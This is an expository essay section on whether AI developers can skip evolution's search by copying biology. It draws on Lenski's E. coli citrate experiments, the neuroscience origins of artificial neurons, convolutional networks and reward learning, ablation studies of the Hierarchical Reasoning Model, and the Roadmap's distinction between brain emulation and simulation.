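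Some information does come from outside the genome. Part of it is chance, which an engineer can ignore, because identical twins have differently wired brains and both work. Kurzweil's million lines also leave out what the egg cell, the womb and the senses contribute, and the chemistry that turns a gene into a working part of a cell. Myers was right that a person who wanted to grow a brain from the genome in a computer would have to simulate this chemistry.

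Even someone who knew the correct number of lines would not know how to find them. There are about 10^60,000,000 possible files of 25 million bytes. Copying avoids searching through them only if people can read the right file from the specimen. Biologists have had the sequence of the human genome for decades, but nobody has yet been able to extract the brain's learning rules from it.

### One learning rule or many tools

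How hard the brain is to copy also depends on what kind of design those lines describe. On one view, the brain relies on a simple, general learning process, and humans are cleverer than other animals mainly because they have more of the same machinery and a culture to learn from. The similarity of the cortex across regions and species, which impressed Bostrom, fits this view. Zador adds that there is no evidence that the human brain uses any basic principle absent from a mouse's.

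Hanson has proposed that the brain is more like a toolbox, in which case there may be no master principle to discover. He compares it to a single-celled organism, which makes many more enzymes than it needs at any one time and can therefore adapt to new conditions by combining them differently. A brain with a large collection of specialized tools could likewise do most tasks in several ways. This would explain why people often recover from brain damage, and why less of the brain is active as a skill becomes familiar. On this account, early humans eventually had enough good tools to copy one another's behavior reliably, and later gains came from culture.

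If there is a single learning rule, it could be very short. Suppose, for illustration, that it takes up a thousandth of Kurzweil's million lines. A small team could write those thousand lines in a few weeks once they knew what to write. Nearly all the remaining work would be the computation needed to run the rule, for which the lifetime figure of 10^24 operations is a natural starting point. But a rule missing one essential part might hardly work at all, so years of study could produce little until researchers found the last part.

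If there are many tools, engineers would have to investigate each one separately, and the work would grow with the number of tools. But a partial copy would be useful, and engineers could leave out tools they didn't need. Hanson guesses that a computer copy of a human brain could lose 50 to 90 percent of its modules and still do many particular jobs. Whole brain emulation would copy all the tools at once, including those nobody understood, but it would require scanning a brain in enough detail.

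Developers could also try to recover what evolution built through training. Another of Cotra's estimates, the genome anchor, gives some idea of how much computation this would take. It assumes a model with as many parameters as the genome has bytes, about 750 million, and training examples that each last for years, because an improvement in the ability to learn may take that long to show. The central estimate is about 10^33 operations, which is a hundred-millionth of evolution's total but nearly a million times as much as the largest training runs of 2026. Cotra doubted that researchers could soon design such a compact model, since nothing like it had appeared.

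Zador's position lies between the two views. Mice raised by foster mothers of another burrowing species still dig the kind of burrow their biological parents dug, so evolution supplies some finished tools. But often it supplies only a framework. Young rats form a mental map the first time they explore an open space, which suggests that the ability to make maps is inborn, though each map's contents come from experience. If a modest set of growth rules builds many such frameworks, engineers could copy the rules instead of copying every tool separately.

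Today's systems lack most of this inheritance and make up for it with data and computing power. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on about 300 billion tokens, or pieces of words, which would take a person roughly 3,000 years to read. Children learn to speak from a tiny fraction of that. What they see and touch may explain part of the difference, but some of it probably comes from evolved machinery that nobody has yet copied.

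## Whether a copied step works without the history behind it

A part copied from an evolved system may not work in a system that lacks the earlier changes it depends on, let alone in another medium. Nobody can yet test this cleanly on brains, but biologists have tested it on a bacterium. They saw a rare evolutionary step happen, found the DNA responsible and put it into close relatives with different histories.

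### One population in twelve

In 1988 the biologist Richard Lenski started twelve populations of the gut bacterium *E. coli* from the same clone. Every day his laboratory moves 1 percent of each population into fresh broth, where the bacteria use up the glucose and multiply a hundredfold, or about 6.6 generations. Every 500 generations the researchers freeze samples that they can later revive.

The broth also contains citrate, at twelve times the concentration of the glucose. *E. coli* can digest citrate inside the cell but can't bring it in when oxygen is present, an inability microbiologists have long used to help identify the species. For more than 30,000 generations no population evolved a way to use it, although each went through billions of mutations, enough to produce almost every single-letter change in its DNA many times. After about 31,500 generations, a few bacteria in one population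 could use citrate weakly. Soon after generation 33,000, descendants that used it better made the population several times larger. No other population had gained the trait after more than 70,000 generations (Jagdish, Morris and colleagues, 2020, *Probing the Deep Genetic Basis of a Novel Trait in Escherichia coli*).

Zachary Blount, a graduate student of Lenski's, considered two explanations. The trait might need an extremely rare mutation that could have happened at any time. Or earlier mutations might have made the trait easier to evolve, in which case bacteria from later in the population's history should gain it more readily. In work published in 2008, he and his colleagues revived frozen bacteria from many points in that history and let them evolve again. *The Evolution of a Key Innovation in an Experimental Population* (Blount, 2011) describes three of these replay experiments.

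In the first of the three experiments, 72 populations evolved under the original conditions for up to 3,700 generations, and four evolved the ability to use citrate. In the other two, the researchers spread bacteria on plates where citrate was the only food and waited for several weeks. Five of 340 cultures produced citrate users in one, and eight of 2,800 did in the other. All 17 successes came from bacteria frozen at generation 20,000 or later. The ancestor produced none, though the researchers tested 8.4 trillion of its cells. The largest experiment gave only weak statistical support (p = 0.08), but the three together gave a p-value below 0.0001.

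Blount estimated the rate of the mutation in the later bacteria at 6.6 × 10^−13 per cell per generation, from only two mutants. The rate in the ancestor was at most 3.6 × 10^−13. Earlier mutations therefore seem to have made the step at least 1.8 times as likely, and perhaps far more, but it was still very rare. A typical single-letter mutation happens hundreds of times as often.

### Moving the DNA

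Blount, Barrick and colleagues (2012), in *Genomic analysis of a key innovation in an experimental Escherichia coli population*, traced the trait to a duplicated stretch of DNA 2,933 base pairs long. *E. coli* already has a gene, *citT*, for a protein that carries citrate into the cell, but normally switches it on only when there is no oxygen. The duplication put a copy of *citT* under the control of a different promoter, a stretch of DNA that switches on a nearby gene. This promoter works when oxygen is present.

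The trait did not require that exact duplication. Blount, Barrick and colleagues also identified the mutations that produced the trait in 14 replays. In eight, the bacteria had made extra copies of some region containing *citT*. In the other six, a mobile piece of DNA had been inserted near the gene.

To test the new arrangement, the researchers inserted one copy into a bacterium from generation 32,000 that had earlier preparatory mutations but could not use citrate. The bacterium gained the trait, but only weakly. After the glucose ran out, it took more than 60 hours to start growing on citrate, longer than the 24 hours between transfers to fresh broth in Lenski's experiment. When the researchers gave it many copies instead, it grew about as well as the citrate users of generation 33,000.

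In *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment*, Leon, D'Alton and colleagues (2018) then put a single copy into bacteria from throughout the population's history, including the ancestor. They measured how well each strain competed against a matching strain without the copy. The advantage was 2.4 percent in a strain with all the preparatory mutations and 1.0 percent in the ancestor, which had none of them. The ancestor's advantage was close to the smallest difference the test could detect. But the copy harmed 11 of 23 other strains. Five of them lost more than 20 percent of their fitness, and the two that the researchers examined closely took much longer to start growing.

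Mutations that helped the bacteria grow on glucose had apparently made the citrate step harmful. Later mutations in the gene *gltA* made up for this. *Fine-tuning citrate synthase flux potentiates and refines metabolic innovation* reports that the first of these later mutations helped the bacteria grow on acetate and helped save the earliest citrate users from extinction. So some of the mutations that evolution needed only repaired damage done by earlier ones.

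Competition was another obstacle. While mutations with large benefits were still common, a lineage with a 1 percent advantage would usually lose to one with a larger advantage. *Evolution of a cross-feeding interaction following a key innovation* explains that highly beneficial mutations became rarer as the populations adapted, which gave weak citrate users time to improve.

Both obstacles made it hard for the step to evolve and persist, but neither stops the copied DNA from working in the ancestor. A trait can therefore work without the history that was necessary to evolve it, and a biologist who inserts the DNA into the ancestor can skip all 31,500 generations.

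### What the recipient supplied

This was an easy test of copying, because the donor and the recipients belonged to the same species, and the copied DNA could be short because the recipient already had everything else the trait needed. To measure how much the recipient contributes, Jagdish and colleagues took 3,985 strains of *E. coli*, each missing a different gene, and tried to give each one many copies of the new arrangement. In 111 cases the bacteria still failed to grow on citrate, so the missing genes are probably necessary for the trait. About a third of them belong to the cell's core metabolism, but others have no known function or no obvious connection with citrate. The true number of necessary genes is probably higher, because the collection leaves out genes that *E. coli* can't live without.

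Having a gene was not always enough, though. The *citT* protein brings in citrate but exports succinate, another food, in exchange. In Lenski's experiment, a later mutation switched on the gene *dctA*, whose protein pumps the succinate back in. Leon and colleagues explain that this mutation turned a weak ability to use citrate into the strong one that made the population expand.

Even a successful addition may fit its host badly. *Genomic and phenotypic evolution of Escherichia coli* describes citrate-using bacteria that evolved for another 2,500 generations, some with citrate as their only food. They adapted quickly, but many cells still died, which suggests a lasting mismatch between the bacterium and its new diet.

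### The dispute over how hard the step was

Van Hofwegen, Hovde and Minnich (2016), in *Rapid Evolution of Citrate Utilization by Escherichia coli by Direct Selection*, argued that the long wait was "an artifact of the experimental conditions". They grew some cultures on citrate alone, and gave others a little glucose or glycerol as well, moving these to fresh broth weekly instead of daily. They got 46 independent citrate users. The first mutations took as few as 12 generations, and the improvements came within 100. Bacteria without *citT* never gained the trait. At least six of the mutants came from Lenski's own ancestral strain, and they took 63 days. One of these arose in broth with the same amounts of glucose and citrate as Lenski's.

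According to the blog Sandwalk (2016), Blount and Lenski replied on Lenski's blog with an essay that discussed, among other points, the speed of these results. Their group has not changed its conclusion. Jagdish and colleagues, who include Blount, write that such mutants are extremely rare "under most conditions" and that the trait in Lenski's experiment depended on the history of one population.

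Both groups may be right about their own experiments. A bacterium that needs 60 hours to start growing on citrate gains very little if it is moved to fresh glucose every day, but it can gain a lot if it is left for a week. It is harder to explain why the ancestor produced no citrate users in 45 days on Blount's plates, which also offered only citrate. Van Hofwegen and colleagues gave the same strain a little other food each week, so its cells kept dividing, which may have given them time to collect the two or more mutations that the full trait seems to need.

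Part of the dispute is over the meaning of "contingent". *Escherichia coli adaptation under prolonged resource exhaustion is characterized by extreme parallelism* points out that biologists use the word both for unlikely events and for events that depend on an earlier one. An event of the second kind can still be quite likely once the earlier one has happened.

Using citrate is not a hard step in Carter's model, which concerns waits of billions of years, but the case shows that a step's difficulty depends on the conditions. The same strain, relying on the same gene, took about 15 years to evolve citrate use with one feeding schedule and nine weeks with another. Biologists could not have learned this from Lenski's twelve populations alone, and they have only one Earth to study. A step that was hard on Earth may therefore be easy for engineers who can choose different conditions, even without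 copying anything.

### Captured photosynthesis

Organisms sometimes acquire already evolved solutions from one another. Blount notes that some *E. coli* from farms and clinics can use citrate because they carry transporter genes that probably came from other species, so these strains did not need the rare mutation.

Photosynthesis has spread in a similar way. Biologists know of only two lineages that permanently captured a photosynthetic bacterium: *Paulinella* and the common ancestor of plants, green algae and red algae. But other complex cells later captured whole algae. At least three lineages separately captured green algae: the euglenids, the chlorarachniophytes and some dinoflagellates. Red algae were captured at least once, and biologists disagree about whether it happened more often. Some dinoflagellates have since captured diatoms and other algae whose chloroplasts came from red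 algae.

These numbers fit the idea that a solution is easier to take over than to invent, but they are small. The fact that the captors took whole algae is more informative. A chloroplast has only one or two hundred genes of its own and relies on many more in the alga's nucleus, so a captor that swallows the whole alga gets those genes too.

The sea slug *Elysia chlorotica* keeps only the chloroplasts from the algae it eats. They can keep working for months, but the slug can't pass them on to its young. *Mesodinium rubrum*, a single-celled predator, keeps both the chloroplasts and the nuclei from the algae it eats. It can use the nuclei for several weeks to maintain the chloroplasts and make more of them.

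### What octopuses and people may share

Intelligence could also depend on something inconspicuous that evolved long before it. The intelligence of other animals at first appears to be evidence against this. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny wormlike creature with an extremely primitive nervous system. Yet Shulman and Bostrom point out that octopuses have more nervous tissue for their size than fish or reptiles, and can remember, communicate visually and use tools. The crow lineage separated from ours about 300 million years ago, yet a crow named Betty, without training, bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube.

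The observation selection effect does not apply to octopuses or crows, so these animals are good evidence that evolution can get from a primitive nervous system to fairly clever behavior without extraordinary luck. They are weaker evidence that it can get from there to human intelligence without such luck. The methods that make a crow clever might not extend that far, just as a chess program can beat any person at chess and be useless for anything else.

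All these animals also descend from the same worm, so they may have inherited features that their later evolution depended on. Eyes, for example, developed in many lineages and vary greatly in structure, but they all use light-sensitive proteins called opsins and some of the same regulatory genes, such as *PAX6*. The common ancestor already had both. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that the ancestor of octopuses and humans may likewise have had "some obscure genetic or physiological mechanism" that was essential for intelligence and took extraordinary luck to evolve. In his slides, Shulman also suggests that the ancestor's brain may have been unusually easy to extend. Nobody has identified such a feature.

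If the feature exists, engineers could easily leave it out. They can't find it by comparing clever animals, because all of them have it. Blount could compare bacteria from before and after the preparatory mutations because Lenski's freezer contained both, but nobody has a frozen sample of the worm. The feature also might not look relevant. Few people studying how bacteria use citrate would have started with a mutation that improves growth on acetate.

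### Copying the whole and copying one idea

Someone who copies a whole system doesn't need to know about its hidden prerequisites. A complete copy of a citrate-using bacterium includes all the supporting genes, whether or not anyone has identified them. Similarly, a whole brain emulation would include the obscure feature if it were detailed enough to capture what the feature does.

An engineer who takes one idea from the brain has to find its prerequisites in the new system or add them. This is harder than moving DNA between two strains of *E. coli*, because a computer program has little in common with a brain. Without those prerequisites, even an idea that is very useful in the brain may work poorly or do harm, as the copied DNA did in 11 of the strains. A failed test of one borrowed idea is therefore weak evidence that the idea doesn't matter.

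Copying the whole solution also preserves parts that only the original needs, such as repairs for earlier damage. An engineer who borrows a single idea can leave those out and may be able to replace the rest. A camera focuses light with a lens, as an eye does, but it doesn't need *PAX6*, which helps an embryo grow an eye, and it detects light with film or an electronic sensor instead of opsins. Someone who copied only the lens would have no way to detect the image it formed.

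## AI designs taken from neuroscience

Anyone who copies a principle has to work out which part of the original matters. Early aviators faced this problem with birds. The German engineer Otto Lilienthal studied the wings of storks and found that an arched surface lifts far better than a flat one. In 1889 he published a book on bird flight as the basis of aviation. He then made about 2,000 glides, steering by swinging his body, until a crash killed him in 1896. The Wright brothers kept the arched wing and added a mechanism that twisted the wingtips in opposite directions, so the pilot could level a tilting aircraft. They left out feathers, muscles and flapping, used propellers for thrust, and chose the exact shape of the wing by testing small models in a wind tunnel.

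The brothers gave different accounts in their letters of how much of this came from birds. In 1900 Wilbur wrote that buzzards seemed to recover their balance by twisting the tips of their wings. In 1941 Orville wrote that he couldn't think of anything they had first learned from birds. He said they had worked out a principle and then watched birds to see whether the birds used it too. He compared this to learning a magician's trick, which is easy to see once you know what to look for.

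The brain's best-known contributions to AI are the artificial neuron, the convolutional network and learning from reward. How much copying helped in each case depends on how much longer researchers would have taken to find the idea if nobody had studied brains or animals.

### Simplified neurons

By the 1940s physiologists knew that a neuron either fires or stays silent, and that signals from other neurons make it more or less likely to fire. In 1943 Warren McCulloch, a neurophysiologist, and Walter Pitts, a logician, reduced this to arithmetic. In the form that later became standard, a unit multiplies each input x by a weight w, adds up the results and fires if the total exceeds a threshold θ:

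output = 1 if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ > θ, and 0 otherwise.

A McCulloch-Pitts unit with two inputs, weights of 1 and a threshold of 1.5 fires only if both inputs do, so it computes the logical "and". With a threshold of 0.5 it computes "or". McCulloch and Pitts left out the neuron's chemistry, branching shape and nearly everything else. The computer scientist Shimon Ullman describes the deep networks that descend from such work as a "highly reductionist" approach to modelling the cortex.

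These early networks did not learn. In 1958 the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt described one that adjusted its weights whenever it gave a wrong answer, but his method could train only a single layer of weights. Backpropagation removed this limit by using the chain rule of calculus to work out how a small change in each weight would affect the error. This doesn't work if units jump from 0 to 1, because a small change in a weight then usually makes no difference to the output. Researchers therefore replaced the jump with a smooth curve. To make deep networks trainable, they gave up the all-or-nothing firing that McCulloch and Pitts had started from. (Some describe the smooth output as a neuron's average firing rate.)

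Neuroscience may still deserve some credit for what followed. In their review *Neuroscience-Inspired Artificial Intelligence* (2017), Hassabis, Kumaran and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind point out that neuroscientists and cognitive scientists were the first to appreciate what backpropagation implied for intelligence. In the 1980s most AI researchers were writing programs that manipulated symbols one step at a time. The smaller group working on networks knew that the brain uses huge numbers of simple units in parallel, which gave them a reason to persist. The brain's example was more a proof that such a system could be intelligent than a design for building one.

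People would probably have invented trainable networks eventually even if they had known nothing about neurons. Statisticians were already fitting weighted sums to data, and logistic regression uses the same formula as a single network unit with a smooth output. But they would have had little reason to expect much from connecting thousands of these units in layers, especially as networks gave disappointing results for decades. Trainable networks could easily have arrived decades later, though this is only a guess.

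### Cells in a cat's visual cortex

In 1959 David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel reported recordings from single cells in the visual cortex of cats. Some cells, which they called simple cells, fired when light fell on one part of a small region of the visual field and stopped firing when it fell on the neighboring part. A simple cell responds best to a bar or edge at a particular angle in a particular place. In 1962 they described complex cells, which respond to a bar at the right angle anywhere within a somewhat larger area. They suggested that each complex cell receives signals from many simple cells.

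Kunihiko Fukushima turned this arrangement into a program, the Neocognitron, in 1980. Units in one layer detected small patterns at particular places. Each unit in the next layer responded if any of several neighboring detectors responded, so the pattern's exact position no longer mattered. Fukushima repeated this pair of layers so that later units could recognize larger patterns made of smaller ones. In 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues used backpropagation to train a network with a similar structure to recognize handwritten digits. Networks of this kind, called convolutional networks, dominated computer vision in the 2010s.

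Fukushima also departed from the biology by treating the detectors in a layer as identical copies of one another, shifted to different positions. Gershman (2024), in *What have we learned about artificial intelligence from studying the brain?*, notes that Hubel and Wiesel's first paper already contradicted this. The cells they recorded responded to regions that varied in shape and ranged from 4 to 10 degrees across. Of 45 cells, 36 responded to only one eye. The cells also differed in how they responded to motion and in how often they fired with no stimulus at all.

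Sharing weights was very useful because it left far fewer to learn. A sheet of 1,000 detectors, each covering a patch of 25 pixels, has 25,000 weights to learn if every detector has its own, but only 25 if they all share the same set. Sharing makes sense because a cat in the left half of a photograph looks much like a cat in the right half. Engineers could have learned this from pictures, without studying the brain. A brain has no obvious way to share weights, since each of its connections is a separate physical object.

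The idea of alternating between detecting a pattern and ignoring its exact position probably came from the cat's cortex. Engineers were already sliding small filters across images to find edges, and they might have thought of stacking them within a few more years. They might also have managed without this structure. Vision transformers, which appeared in 2020, have much less of it built in and can match convolutional networks when developers train them on enough images, so one benefit of copying the brain was that networks needed less training data.

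The case also shows that people can borrow successfully from a system they partly misunderstand. Gershman points out that models based on Hubel and Wiesel's account explain surprisingly little of what cells in the visual cortex do. The part of the account that Fukushima borrowed was still useful by itself.

### Learning from reward

Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from a reward signal, grew out of experiments on animals. A dog that hears a bell before each meal starts to salivate at the bell. If a light then regularly comes on before the bell, the dog may also salivate at the light, though food has never directly followed the light. Psychologists call this second-order conditioning.

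Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto wanted to explain such results and to build machines that could learn. The method that Sutton published in 1988, temporal-difference learning, gives each situation a value V, which is a prediction of future reward. When one situation leads to the next, the learner calculates an error δ and corrects the earlier prediction:

δ = r + γV(next) − V(now)

V(now) becomes V(now) + αδ

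Here r is any reward received on the way, γ reduces the value of later rewards, and α sets the speed of learning. Suppose the bell has a value of 1 and the light has a value of 0. The light comes on and the bell follows, with no food yet. With γ at 1, the error is 0 + 1 − 0 = 1, and if α is 0.1, the light's value rises to 0.1. After many repetitions, the light predicts food almost as well as the bell does. The learner can improve its guess without waiting for the final outcome, which matters in a long game.

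Neuroscientists found the match with the brain afterwards. In 1997 Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague compared the method with recordings from monkeys' dopamine neurons, which release a chemical involved in learning and motivation. These neurons fired in a burst when a monkey received juice unexpectedly. Once the monkey had learned that a cue came before the juice, they fired at the cue instead. If the juice didn't come, their firing dropped at the moment it was due. The bursts and the drop look like positive and negative values of δ.

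This match can't have helped anyone invent the algorithm, which was nine years old by then. Animal behavior may have helped, but Gershman doubts that it helped much. Sutton and Barto wrote about conditioning in 1981 and again in 1990, using largely the same experiments. Only the 1990 publication includes the temporal-difference method, because by then they had worked out what problem a reward-seeking machine has to solve. Gershman argues that if the experiments had strongly suggested the algorithm, Sutton and Barto could have found it in 1981. The idea could also have come from computing, since Arthur Samuel had written a checkers program in the 1950s that adjusted its evaluation of a position using its evaluations of later ones.

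Hassabis and colleagues give research on conditioning more credit in this history, calling the method's development "inextricably intertwined" with it. They consider second-order conditioning especially relevant because it gave Sutton and Barto an effect that their theory had to explain. Neither account gives dopamine a role in the method's invention. Dopamine became useful later, as a sign that the method was worth pursuing, because an algorithm that evolution and engineers reach separately is less likely to be a dead end. Gershman accepts this use of neuroscience and prefers it to looking for inspiration.

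### The dispute over the size of the debt

Hassabis and colleagues argue that the range of possible designs for a mind is vast and that very few of them work, so it makes sense to examine the brain, the one system known to succeed. They are interested in its algorithms and overall organization and see little need to reproduce its circuits. They also credit neuroscience with several newer techniques. In experience replay, which they trace to theories about how the hippocampus helps to train the rest of the brain, a program stores past events and learns from them again later. DeepMind used it in a program that learned to play Atari games. Dropout, which they connect with the randomness of real neurons, switches off random units during training so that a network can't rely too heavily on any of them.

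Experience replay and dropout each have more than one possible origin. The computer scientist Long-Ji Lin described experience replay for learning machines in 1992, three years before the best-known statement of the hippocampal theory. Dropout may have come from a part of biology outside neuroscience. The researchers who introduced it compared it to sexual reproduction, which breaks up combinations of genes and so favors genes that work well with many partners.

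In *Catalyzing Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI*, Zador, Escola and colleagues (2022) call neuroscience "an essential driver" of progress in AI and ask for more investment in work that combines the two. They propose an embodied Turing test, in which an artificial animal must deal with the physical world as skillfully as its living counterpart. This would shift attention from language and games to abilities that animals have developed over more than 500 million years. The proposal is about what AI researchers could still gain from neuroscience, so it could be right even if neuroscience has contributed little to AI so far.

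Gershman thinks neuroscience has contributed little to AI design. In his account, the brain loosely inspired AI researchers, but ideas flowed mostly in the other direction. Neuroscientists took information theory, Fourier analysis and statistical decision theory from other fields and used them to interpret their recordings. He argues that nobody can find a principle just by looking at neural activity, because an observer needs some theory to know which details matter. Orville Wright made a similar point when he compared learning flight from a bird to learning magic from a magician, since in both cases you notice the trick only once you know what to look for. This is a serious problem for anyone who expects to read a design from the brain. Fukushima seems to be a partial exception, because he took the arrangement of simple and complex cells from the biologists' own description and the resulting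 design worked.

Adam Marblestone, a former DeepMind neuroscience researcher, accepts much of this history but expects neuroscience to contribute more to AI in future. He says in Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* that the transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, "owes little to the brain". He divides machine learning into architectures, learning rules and training signals, and thinks engineers have largely mastered the first two but done much less with the third. Language models mostly learn from one simple signal, which is whether they predicted the next piece of text correctly.

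Marblestone suspects that much of the brain's evolution went into its equivalent of these signals. In *Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain*, a December 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he suggests that different parts of the brain learn from different signals, which switch on at different stages of development. He draws on Byrnes's theory that a mostly fixed part of the brain trains the part that learns. A fruit fly has about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, which send signals to separate compartments of its learning center. In songbirds, dopamine neurons respond to how closely a note matches the song the bird learned from its tutor, and these error signals subside when the bird sings to a mate. In mice, a disproportionate share of the brain's distinct cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, where Byrnes's theory places most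 of the fixed part.

These findings show that animals have elaborate reward systems, but nobody has yet shown that an AI system with similar rewards would learn better. Some of the signals, such as a squirrel's interest in acorns, would be no use to an engineer. Marblestone himself says that the theory is not worked out in detail and that testing it would probably require very large brain-mapping projects and more than a few years. If he is right, the brain's design includes hundreds or thousands of separate signals, and copying a single principle would capture little of it.

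### The Hierarchical Reasoning Model

Researchers can test whether a feature borrowed from the brain helps a new AI design by removing it and measuring the effect, a method called ablation. They did this in 2025 and 2026 with a small network from Sapient Intelligence, a company in Singapore. The same method can't show how computer vision would have developed without the earlier research on cats.

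In *Hierarchical Reasoning Model*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) took several ideas from the cortex. Its higher areas form more abstract representations than its lower ones, the two work at different speeds, and feedback between areas lets the brain refine an answer. Their network likewise has a slow module for planning and a fast one for details. The fast module updates its internal state several times while the slow module's state stays fixed. The slow module then updates once, which gives the fast one a new starting point. After a few of these cycles, the network computes its answer from the slow module's state. An outer loop can repeat the whole process up to 16 times, each time starting from the previous result.

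The model has 27 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards, and its designers trained it on about 1,000 examples for each type of puzzle. They reported a score of 40.3 percent on ARC-AGI-1, a test in which the solver sees a few pairs of colored grids, works out the rule that connects them and applies it to a new grid. OpenAI's much larger o3-mini-high scored 34.5 percent.

ARC Prize, the organization behind the test, evaluated the model on hidden puzzles and then studied which parts of it mattered. *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* reports verified scores of 32 percent on ARC-AGI-1 and 2 percent on the harder ARC-AGI-2. When the researchers replaced the two modules with an ordinary transformer of the same size, without tuning it, the score was within about 5 points of the original model's. The original also did more computation, which may explain part of the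 gap.

The outer loop mattered much more. Going from one pass to two raised the score by 13 points, and going from one to eight doubled it. Most of this benefit came during training. Training with up to 16 passes raised the score by over 15 points, even when the network made only one pass in the test. Wang and colleagues could also credit the loop to the brain, because they list feedback among the brain's principles. But as ARC Prize notes, an earlier design called the Universal Transformer had a refinement loop and a way of deciding when to stop.

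*Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) dropped the biological reasoning and kept the repeated refinement. Its Tiny Recursive Model has one network instead of two and treats the two internal states as a current answer and working notes. With 7 million parameters, it scored 45 percent on ARC-AGI-1 and 8 percent on ARC-AGI-2. Jolicoeur-Martineau also tested individual changes on very hard Sudoku puzzles. *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (Glass, Zhang and Swoboda, 2026) later merged the two states into one and ran similar tests with a somewhat different training recipe.

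| Design | Sudoku puzzles solved | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical Reasoning Model | 55.0% | Jolicoeur-Martineau |
| Tiny Recursive Model: one network, two states | 87.4% | Jolicoeur-Martineau |
| The same with separate fast and slow networks | 82.4% | Jolicoeur-Martineau |
| The same with the original's training shortcut | 56.5% | Jolicoeur-Martineau |
| One state, with every part replaced at each step | 55.0% | Glass and colleagues |
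| One state, with every part changing at the same slower speed | 81.9% | Glass and colleagues |
| One state, with parts changing at many different speeds | 91.2% | Glass and colleagues |

The training shortcut lowered performance the most. It calculates corrections only for the last steps of the process, which saves memory. Wang and colleagues had also recommended it as more biologically plausible than tracing the error back through every step. Tracing the error back further raised the Tiny Recursive Model's score by about 31 points, so in this case following the brain, or a theory about it, probably made the design worse.

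The difference in speeds helped even without separate modules. When every part of the single state changed completely at each step, the network solved over 99 percent of its training puzzles but only 55 percent of new ones, which suggests that it had memorized much of the training data. Glass and colleagues think slowly changing parts prevent this because they average the results of many steps, and the network reads its answer only from those parts. Their explanation has little to do with a planner directing a worker. Engineers had also built networks with several speeds before, including one in 2014 whose units update at different clock rates.

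The two modules' roles also differ from those their designers intended. In *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, Rodrigues and Kang (2026) took the internal state from one puzzle and inserted it while the model was solving another. The slow state carried the developing solution in Sudoku, but in mazes the fast state carried the route for most of the process, and replacing it cut the share of valid paths by 43 to 56 percentage points. They also found that a recurrent transformer with a single state solved slightly more whole Sudoku puzzles than the hierarchical model.

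Ren and Liu (2026), in *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?*, question whether the model plans. On a hard Sudoku, its error often stays level for many passes and then suddenly falls to zero, as if it were guessing until one guess worked. It sometimes fails on a puzzle with only one empty cell. They raised its Sudoku score from 55.0 to 96.9 percent by also training it on easier puzzles and giving it more chances to guess.

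General-purpose models have since scored far higher than the Hierarchical Reasoning Model on ARC-AGI-2. According to ARC Prize (2025), the best commercial model it had verified by December 2025, Anthropic's Opus 4.5, scored 37.6 percent at a cost of $2.20 per task, compared with the Hierarchical Reasoning Model's 2 percent at $1.68 per task. ARC-AGI-3 is a newer test in which the solver has to explore an unfamiliar environment and work out what to aim for. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7 percent with the standard setup and 99.9 percent with one that preserves its reasoning between requests. Comparing such models with a network that has 27 million parameters and no pretraining is unfair. Still, the general-purpose models grew out of work on the transformer, and their developers did not need to copy the cortex's hierarchy to reach these scores.

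### How much search the brain has saved

The ideas that designers took from neuroscience, such as adding up weighted inputs, or looking for a pattern locally and then ignoring its exact position, can each be described in a sentence. Even a short hint can save a lot of work. A thief who knows two digits of a five-digit combination has 1,000 possibilities left instead of 100,000. But copying an idea from neuroscience saves almost nothing if designers would have tried that idea first anyway.

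Simplified neurons seem to have been a valuable hint, because few people would have bet on large networks without the brain's example. Copying the visual cortex probably saved a few years and a lot of training images. Research on dopamine did not speed up the invention of temporal-difference learning, and the two modules of the Hierarchical Reasoning Model added little that engineers did not already have. Copying the brain's principles has shortened the search for AI in places but has not yet replaced it, and in every case researchers did most of the remaining work with mathematics, computing power and trial and error.

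These estimates can't be precise, partly because the same people often worked in both fields. Sutton and Barto were thinking about animals and machines at once, and even they might not be able to say which thought came first. A finished idea also looks more obvious than it was, which makes the hint from neuroscience seem unnecessary. It is just as easy to give the brain too much credit, because it does so many things that someone can usually find something in it that resembles a technique that works. "Hierarchical Reasoning Model" gives a biological reason for nearly every part of its design, so the brain could have been credited whichever part turned out to matter.

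Histories of AI also tend to mention successes such as the convolutional network and omit the many brain-inspired designs that failed. Testing whether the brain is a good guide would require counting those failures too, and comparing the success rate with that of ideas from elsewhere. Nobody seems to have done this. An ablation can't answer the question, because it measures what a component contributes, not how long people would have taken to think of it without studying the brain.

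Copying the brain could save much more searching if researchers found something in it that engineers would be unlikely to reach alone. The training signals Marblestone describes are a candidate, since evolution may have needed millions of years of trial and error to tune them. They would also be easier to test than the older cases. Researchers could train two identical networks, one with signals taken from an animal and one with the best signals engineers had devised for the same task, and compare how much experience each needed.

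## Whole brain emulation as a direct copy

Whole brain emulation copies everything in the brain, including any unknown features its abilities depend on, so engineers don't have to pick the right idea to borrow. They might not need to know why the brain works, but they would need a very large number of measurements of it.

### Emulation and simulation

The word "emulation" comes from computing, where an emulator lets one machine run software written for another by reproducing the other machine's processor and memory. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) contrast emulation with simulation in their technical report *Whole Brain Emulation*, often called the Roadmap. A simulation only has to produce the same results as the original, while an emulation has to produce them through the same internal process. A language model that wrote exactly like the diary it was trained on would therefore still be a simulation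 of the diarist.

The Roadmap also puts the difference in symbols. Let x(t) be the state of a brain at time t, I(t) its input from the senses and O(t) its output, such as movement. Then

x(t+1) = f(I(t), x(t))

O(t) = g(x(t))

where f is the rule that takes the brain from one state to the next. A model has its own rules, F and G. It simulates the brain if it starts in a matching state, receives the same inputs and gives the same outputs within some tolerance. It emulates the brain if F is also the same rule as f, apart from a one-to-one relabeling of the states. The difference shows up in new situations, because two different rules can agree on every input anyone has tried and disagree on the next one.

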